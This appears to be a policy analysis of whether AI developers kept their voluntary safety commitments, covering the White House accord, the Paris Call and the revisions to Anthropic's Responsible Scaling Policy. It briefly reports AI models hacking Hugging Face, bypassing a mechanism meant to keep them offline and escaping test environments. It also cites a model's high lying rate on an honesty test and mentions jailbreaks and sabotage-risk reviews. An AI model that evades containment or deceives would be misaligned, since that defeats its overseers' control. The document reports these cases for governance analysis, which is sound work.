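The Seoul commitments were more specific, and by late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published the safety framework they had promised. Signing therefore predicted publication moderately well. Whether companies follow their frameworks matters most when they are about to release a new model.

Much of the evidence on whether AI developers kept their safety commitments comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct and keeps a public record of apparent violations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's complaints against several developers. The group looks for broken promises, so its record can't show how often companies keep them.

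In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first launch the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards (Fortune, 2026). If that is right, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently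 for long periods (Fortune, 2026).

Gallagher points out that OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability. So on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on a result the company can't reliably obtain. She adds that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous.

In OpenAI's favour, it called the model High when it could have used the lack of definitive evidence as a reason not to. It also introduced other protections with the model, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced features, according to Fortune (2026). The framework therefore seems to have somewhat influenced the launch, even if OpenAI did less than it had promised.

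A more serious accusation followed in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that one of the models appeared to meet the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must have certain safeguards in place before it continues development. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. OpenAI paused parts of its training, but only after the hack, so the pause is weak evidence that the framework would have prevented such an accident.

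Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to do new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

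Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and that the evaluations of that model still applied. It later said that further evaluations had confirmed that the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google may also have evaluated the update, as it had promised, without publishing the results.

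Google has since revised its framework. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the revision makes it easier to understand when the company reassesses new versions of a model, which should make a similar dispute easier to settle.

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI's framework was due in February 2025. The company published a draft that month that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months late. The August version included an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model if it lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK.

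A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. The company may have improved the model's honesty because of its rule, or it may have trained the model to pass this particular test.

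xAI's is the clearest case because its framework contained a number that anyone could compare with the result. A company with a vaguer framework could have released the same model without anyone being able to show that it had broken a rule. Counting accusations is therefore a poor way to rank companies, since it penalises those that make precise promises.

All three companies argued that their promises didn't require what the critics wanted. None claimed that it was free to ignore a voluntary commitment. This suggests that companies expect some harm from openly breaking their word, but that they can often avoid it by interpreting the promise narrowly. In February 2026, Anthropic instead rewrote its policy.

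The cases can't show what these companies would have done if they had not signed. Even without a framework, a developer might restrict a model that is good at hacking, if only to avoid lawsuits. But it would have had no 50% limit, so it would not have had to explain why 71.9% was acceptable.

### Ratings from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) graded developers on a scale from A+ to F. Anthropic again had the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader range of tests. Google DeepMind was also near the top. The same three companies had the highest scores on the 2023 commitments.

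That agreement suggests that both ratings measure something fairly stable, but it could be openness as much as safety. The institute also surveyed companies about practices such as outside testing before a release and whistleblower protection. A survey can reveal good practices that a company has never published, but it favours companies that answer.

The index grades companies' general safety practices, so it can't replace a check on whether they kept particular promises. The institute also has its own position to promote, since it organised a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development.

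### The White House accord

The six companies whose leaders signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to Mascellino, they agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The company also ensures that its models don't hack into other systems.
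2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord contained no penalties and no timetable (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). It also came from one of the companies it was supposed to restrict. The idea began with a conversation Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support for it.

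Meta had refused to sign the EU's code a year earlier, saying it went too far. Its support for a text that its chief executive had drafted is almost no evidence that the text is demanding, since people seldom write rules for themselves that they can't accept. The other five signatures are somewhat more informative, but those companies also gave up little by signing, since they had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

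Internal controls were already common, though they did not always work. OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face attack had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. Outside audits probably add more to existing practice, but Illinois law will require them of the largest developers starting in 2028. For some signatories, then, the accord mainly means paying sooner for audits they already expected to need.

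Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign. This shows that a company could stay out, but not why these two did. Microsoft and Amazon had averaged 70% on the 2023 commitments, about the same as the 71% average for the five accord signatories that had also signed in 2023.

The accord's supporters disagreed about what it would lead to. Basu took David Sacks's praise for the companies to mean that the job was done. Dario Amodei, who had called the accord only a start, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to the Associated Press. The text supports both readings because it leaves the companies to police themselves but says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. Zuckerberg also called the accord a start, so we can't tell from that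 alone whether a signatory wants legislation. The companies' response to a bill that made the four layers compulsory would be much better evidence of what they want.

On 3 December the companies met Trump's AI task force and accepted dates for some of the work, which Stan listed:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
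| Choose an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic standards that the controls must meet | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have a board committee meet and review its compliance | End of January 2027 |

Signing in September led to something more specific within about two months, which is more than a sceptic might have predicted. But even a company that cared little about safety could easily meet the December deadlines by assigning some staff, hiring a firm and publishing a plan. The last item, the meeting, is weaker still, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to hold it.

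Auditing achieves little if the standards are weak, as Gallagher argued months before the accord. She compared AI with finance, where an independent board writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision, so companies don't write the rules for their own audits. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards together, which gives them much more control over their standards than companies have over accounting rules.

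Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, will make a useful comparison in 2027. If they also hire outside auditors and set up board committees, the accord probably made little difference to the companies that signed it. If only the six signatories do, that would be some evidence that the accord mattered, though it could not be strong evidence with so few companies to compare.

### The Paris Call

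Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced another set of promises. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The Dutch government's list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine of each, because it adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

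Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI appear on both lists. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. The shutdown promise is fairly specific, and it is relevant after a year in which models broke out of test environments. It could reduce harm if the companies built mechanisms that worked against an uncooperative model, but the text doesn't require anyone to test them.

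The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep the promise without changing anything it does. The signatories recognised the value of stronger arrangements for sharing reports of serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk.

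It is too early to observe what the signatories did afterwards, but their earlier record shows how little the list of names reveals:

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | Signed | Signed |
| Google | 77% | Signed | – |
| Microsoft | 73% | – | Signed |
| Amazon | 67% | – | – |
| Meta | 67% | Signed | – |
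| Nvidia | 50% | Signed | – |
| Cohere | 43% | – | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign in 2023 | Signed | – |

Google did not sign the Paris Call, although it already had a safety framework and had scored far higher on the 2023 commitments than Cohere, which did sign. Politics may explain some of these choices better than safety does. Google and Meta had just signed an accord with a president who opposed strict regulation, and their own government had declined to join the Paris Call. But OpenAI and Anthropic were in the same position and signed both the accord and the Paris Call.

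## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

A company signs the Paris Call once, but Anthropic has repeatedly revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in public. Its change log lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Observers can therefore compare what the company promised when a pause looked distant with what it did as one came closer.

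### The idea

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a safety framework for AI developers. If a test finds an ability that the developer's current protections can't handle safely, the developer stops building more capable models until better protections are ready.

METR hoped to win over both people who wanted to halt AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, since both could accept a rule that stops development only when danger appears. But because people with such different views can accept the rule, a developer's acceptance is weak evidence that the rule is strict. A developer that expects no dangerous abilities to emerge for ten years can promise to pause if they do, and expect the promise not to restrict it during that time.

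METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It also worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A company could suspend its commitment and continue its work if it thought its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

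Some early critics doubted even this modest case. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* predicted that the framework would be "negative by default" and proposed building on established risk management methods instead. Anyone who took Anthropic's adoption as proof that the policy was sound would have been more confident in it than its designers were.

### Version 1 and the promise to pause

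In the first version, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to make the model's weights hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. Before Anthropic released it, world-class experts would have to try and fail to get help from it that could lead to a catastrophe.

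Anthropic planned to test for these abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also accounts for better training methods. It set the warning thresholds low enough to leave a sixfold margin before danger. If a model crossed a threshold before the protections were ready, the company would pause training. It called the level 3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

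The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government that year, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

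The promise to pause was very stringent on paper, but Anthropic's expected loss from adopting it depended on how likely a pause was. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance of reaching a threshold unprepared within three years, and a 25% chance that its promise will still apply in full by then. If a pause would cost $1 billion, the promise costs $50 million on average. A company that valued the reputational benefit at $60 million would make the promise whether or not it meant to pause. The tests are better evidence of sincerity because they required money and staff from the start.

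Anthropic's record on those tests in the first year was good but imperfect. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and that tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. These small admissions suggest that someone at the company was checking its conduct against the policy. But the company also relaxed the rules it had not met, extending the interval between tests to six months and dropping the fixed margin.

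### A wider escape clause

Those changes came with version 2, which took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, but footnote 18 adds an escape clause.

| | When the company could relax its requirements | What it would do in return |
|---|---|---|
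| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Rivals' work poses an unacceptable risk and other remedies have failed | Admit that its own work is no longer safe |
| Version 1, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Consult governments and explain itself publicly where possible |
| Version 2, 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |

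The condition in version 2 was much easier to meet. If Anthropic had four serious rivals, and each had an independent 70% chance of having equivalent protections when it reached a threshold, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one fell short. Anthropic could still have paused, since under the clause it only "might" lower its requirements. But anyone who read the footnote should have become much less confident that Anthropic would pause alone.

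Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, later noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the clause had made all the commitments conditional in principle. They added that they had already thought an actual pause unlikely.

Version 2 also changed what would trigger stronger protections. Anthropic decided that the self-copying abilities it had worried about in 2023 did not justify level 3, and turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. A company might make this change because it had learned more about the risk or because it found the old threshold inconvenient.

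### The protections of May 2025

The policy's first expensive test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the level 3 protections. On 14 May, Anthropic loosened the security standard in version 2.2 of the policy. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so it no longer covered a skilled employee who wanted to steal the model weights. Loosening a requirement in the month one has to meet it is a bad sign for stringency, even if the old requirement was unrealistic.

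The protections against misuse are more impressive. Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he believes that without something very much like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions. Several departments had to cooperate, including people with other priorities, and the classifiers sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. Staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard knew they would have to explain the change in the next public report.

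Karnofsky works for Anthropic, so he is not neutral. But he was arguing for replacing the old policy, and its successes made that harder to justify, so his account of them is somewhat more credible. He was also unsure whether the result justified the effort.

Anthropic activated the protections before it knew that it needed them. It could no longer show that the risk was low, but more than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that wanted to wait could have used this uncertainty as a reason. Anthropic's decision is therefore fair evidence that it was sincere about accepting burdens of this size, and the policy's operation since then shows that level 3 was feasible.

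The classifiers' effect on safety is less certain. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed in reply to Karnofsky that about ten hours of work could defeat the restrictions on any model, which would barely delay a serious weapon builder. One of his examples concerned a chemical weapon that the protections did not cover. A researcher involved in that example replied that bypassing the biological filters had later taken about 40 hours, and that a fix had followed.

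Anthropic's example also influenced competitors. Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and that some companies later built similar classifiers. Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies with such frameworks by early 2026.

### A separate document for California

Anthropic met its legal duties under California's SB 53 with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and continued to describe the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

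A company has good reasons to keep the two documents separate. Lawyers want precise terms that a company can prove it has met, while a voluntary policy can include ambitions and guesses. But a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is easier to drop. A company that wanted to bind itself could put its most expensive promise in the document that the state can enforce. Observers of Anthropic's two documents should have checked which one contained the promise to pause, and given less weight to anything found only in the voluntary one.

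### Version 3 drops the promise

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble showing that its models were below the next thresholds. The first threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

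Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, was much more demanding. Karnofsky wrote that people generally understood it to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to do that within about two years except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect was similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the threshold in that time.

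On 24 February, Anthropic released version 3.

| Subject | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks it can't reduce to an acceptable level | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No commitment to pause |
| Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required, subject to the escape clause | Required whatever competitors do |
| Protection from state-backed hackers | Expected at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
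| Public assessment of risk | Summaries of reports when it released a model | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some internal models |
| Future safety work | Stronger safeguards at each higher level | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |

Anthropic explained that its tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. A single company might also be unable to put the strongest protections in place, since the research institute RAND considered its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

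Karnofsky emphasised the policy's design more than politics. He had pushed for the change since February 2025 because he thought the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require it to slow down or pause. That could greatly damage the company and, in his view, bring the public little benefit. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

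This admission embarrasses the company, but it also supports the change Karnofsky wanted, so it calls for more caution than his account of the classifiers. Still, the mechanism is plausible. If a company has promised to pause when a test gives a certain result, it has a reason to avoid that result, and the reason grows stronger the more it would lose by pausing. Dropping the promise removes this pressure, but letting an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would also reduce it, while keeping the promise.

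Karnofsky also said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He wanted policies like this to push companies to build safeguards quickly, give legislators tested practices to copy, and create agreement about the risks. In its 2023 proposal, METR included an escape clause and wrote that it expected voluntary commitments not to be enough, which supports his account of the original idea. The proposal doesn't show what Anthropic told people about its own version, in which the company printed the commitment to pause in bold.

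### What the staff had told people

Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Employees also told him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. He had replied that such protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would end up changing the requirement, which it did.

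Habryka's main written evidence is an online exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic seemed not to have read it. After version 3 came out, Hubinger said he had been describing the conditions the policy set, and had not claimed that they would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

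Mowshowitz (2026) collected the wider debate in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that much of the first version and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this reflected poor judgement, including his own. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the company had hoped that legislators would copy the commitments.

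Some critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz agreed, and gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the rule. He concluded that the company should now speak of intentions and stop using the word "commitment".

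Anthropic's policy was a real commitment where keeping it had moderate costs, but it was close to empty for the pause, which would have cost the most. Karnofsky argued that the company could not simply change the policy whenever it liked, because the revision had taken a year of hard work. A promise that is this hard to revise can affect small decisions, as the work on the classifiers suggests. But a year of meetings and some bad publicity matter little in a decision worth billions of dollars. Breaking the promise does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors, who later bought a record amount of its shares.

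### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3, but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, because admitting to high risk in a report would cause less outcry than breaking a promise. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

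They thought Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause later, which would tempt it to claim that it contributed little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They preferred the third because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

Williams and Freund valued the Risk Reports because no other frontier developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. But Anthropic still set its own goals, judged its own progress and chose what to redact. It had to get an independent review only if the model was extremely capable and the report was significantly redacted. Williams and Freund suggested some undemanding ways for Anthropic to bind itself further, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.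 Anthropic had not done so, which is a small sign that it wanted flexibility even where firm promises would have been easy to keep.

### What happened after version 3

In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the company's choice of reviewer.

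Anthropic also met some of its new goals. By April it had launched the promised research projects on unconventional forms of security. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it had also aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is evidence that the goal was feasible and that Anthropic was still making some effort, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

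METR's reviews are a more independent check. They began with a pilot in October 2025, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly.

Two months later METR (2026) was much more critical of the first Risk Report. It judged that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating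 it.

Anthropic then gave METR extensive access to private data for a further review. This is better evidence of sincerity than most of the company's promises, because Anthropic already knew that METR would publish unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact private information from the review, though METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

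Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve. The company based the decision on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier, it had written that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold. Zinner noted that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

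This threshold is essentially the second, more demanding one from the old policy. Had that policy still applied, Anthropic would have had to meet a security standard that Karnofsky considered out of reach, pause, or invoke the escape clause. That commitment would have taken effect less than nine months after the company dropped it. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold committed Anthropic only to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

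Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once doing so no longer required a pause. The November declaration fits his prediction, since Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold before seeing clear proof in any one model. But if METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the company was still about four months late, even with little at stake. The review and the legal duty to inform investors may also have forced the announcement.

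On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, although its policy no longer required it to do so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause, based on an essay by Dario Amodei.

### A distant cost or a collective failure?

This history has two main interpretations. One is that Anthropic promised to pause because the burden of pausing was still distant, and dropped the promise when that burden became imminent. The other is that the company was sincere but faced a collective-action problem, in which each developer would accept restraint if the others did but none could sustain it alone.

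An invented example shows why the decision to drop the promise can't settle the matter. Two companies of different kinds each face a rival that may or may not pause. The numbers show how much each values the outcome:

| | Both pause | It pauses alone | It races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere company | 10 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Insincere company | 2 | 1 | 12 | 4 |

The sincere company does better by pausing only if it sees at least a 43% chance that its rival will pause too. The insincere company never does better by pausing. If the chance is 20%, both race, and both drop any promise to pause. But only the sincere company would gain from a law that made everyone pause. Its payoff would rise from 4 to 10, while the insincere company's would fall from 4 to 2.

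Anthropic's record on such laws is inconclusive. It supported California's SB 53 and the audits in Illinois, but neither would make any developer pause, and it was lukewarm about the stronger SB 1047. Williams and Freund thought that it had done less to win regulation than its own argument called for. There are signs of a change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company would propose a policy on the speed of AI development, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. Backing a specific bill that slowed Anthropic as much as its rivals would be much better evidence for the second reading than publishing another framework.

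The timing supports the first reading. Anthropic kept the protections it had already put in place and dropped the ones it expected to need within about two years. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. It added some of the thresholds in March 2025, but in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined. The problem of competition was already known. METR had described it in the month Anthropic adopted the policy, but Anthropic still presented its promise as unilateral. In the company's defence, Karnofsky recalled that the prospects for strong regulation looked much better in 2023, so its leaders could reasonably have hoped that a law would bind their rivals before Anthropic had to keep the promise.

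The classifiers, the invitations to METR and the advance announcement of the change favour the second reading. A company that cared only about appearances could have kept the promise on paper and quietly decided that every new model fell short of the threshold. The wider escape clause fits both readings, since a sincere company would want protection from careless rivals and an insincere one would want a way out.

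Karnofsky rejected part of the second reading. He did not see the race as a coordination problem, because he thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, those rivals resemble the insincere company in the table, and no voluntary promise could have persuaded them to stop. Anthropic's promise could then have been sincere but still unsound as a way to slow the industry.

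The two readings are also compatible. People at Anthropic may have believed in the promise and found it easy to make because they did not expect it to become burdensome soon. That would explain why the company accepted real burdens in 2025 but balked at much larger ones in 2026.

The November pause is hard to explain under either reading. A company that made promises only while they required little sacrifice would be unlikely to hold back its products less than two weeks after its shares began trading. But if competition makes it pointless to pause alone, Anthropic should not have done so. Part of the explanation may be that it paused general releases, which is less drastic than pausing training because a company can keep improving models it doesn't sell. The pause is also too recent to know how long it will last or how much it will cost. In April Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that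 he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at serious sacrifice to itself.

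## Adoption by those who gain: regulators, auditors and unbound competitors

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was the company's own policy. A law is harder to undo, but the legislators who pass a safety law don't have to delay a product or pay an auditor, and some of its supporters will benefit from it. Their adoption is therefore evidence of different things than a developer's.

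### What each party gains

A politician who enacts a safety law gets credit for it immediately. When Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, his press release, as quoted by Morrison Foerster, called it "the first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation". He also described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

A law also gives politicians some protection from blame. If an AI disaster happens in a state without a safety law, voters will ask why it had none. But they will probably never find out that a law is useless if no disaster happens. Politicians therefore have a reason to pass something visible whether or not it works, though they risk angering the companies, which can campaign against them.

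Agencies can gain powers and money from the safety laws they enforce. New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, and large developers must pay the office's running costs. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. An agency with that ambition would probably welcome the law whether or not it made models safer.

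Auditors and testing companies gain customers when safety rules call for their services. HackerOne, a security company, urged the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice to include red-teaming and rewards for people who report flaws. In *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, its policy staff, Booth and Woolslayer, welcomed the inclusion of many of its recommendations in the final text. These may well be good practices, but a company that sells such services would recommend them even if they were not.

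Competitors gain if a rule slows down only their larger rivals. Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about the model but doesn't need a safety framework, so supporting the law would commit it to little. The law's registered supporters include small AI companies such as Elicit, which makes a research assistant. Their support is weak evidence that the law is sound, although a company that builds products on larger developers' models may also want those models to be safe.

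### What lawmakers add

Legislators owe a duty to the public that a company's directors don't, and they have to hear objections before they act. California's SB 53 is an example, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025). After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to study how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, and SB 53 put some of its recommendations into law.

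Three business groups then objected that a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They worried that hackers might steal the risk summaries that companies would have to send to the state. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

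By then legislators had already made large concessions to the bill's opponents. They had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They did not grant the 60 days. They added no new duties for small developers but acknowledged in the law that such companies might pose catastrophic risks in future.

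A bill that has been through this process probably has no glaring defect that its opponents could have pointed out. That is some evidence that the bill is sound, which a company's private decision to adopt a policy doesn't provide. But the same process moves a bill towards what its opponents will tolerate. The expert group had emphasised independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on developer size, but the final law requires no audits and has a revenue threshold. The last major amendments also came six days before the committee's hearing, so late that the committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions.

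Enactment is better evidence that a rule will bind companies than that the rule is sound, because it mainly adds legal force. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own published framework, and the Attorney General can sue it if it doesn't. In New York, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs.

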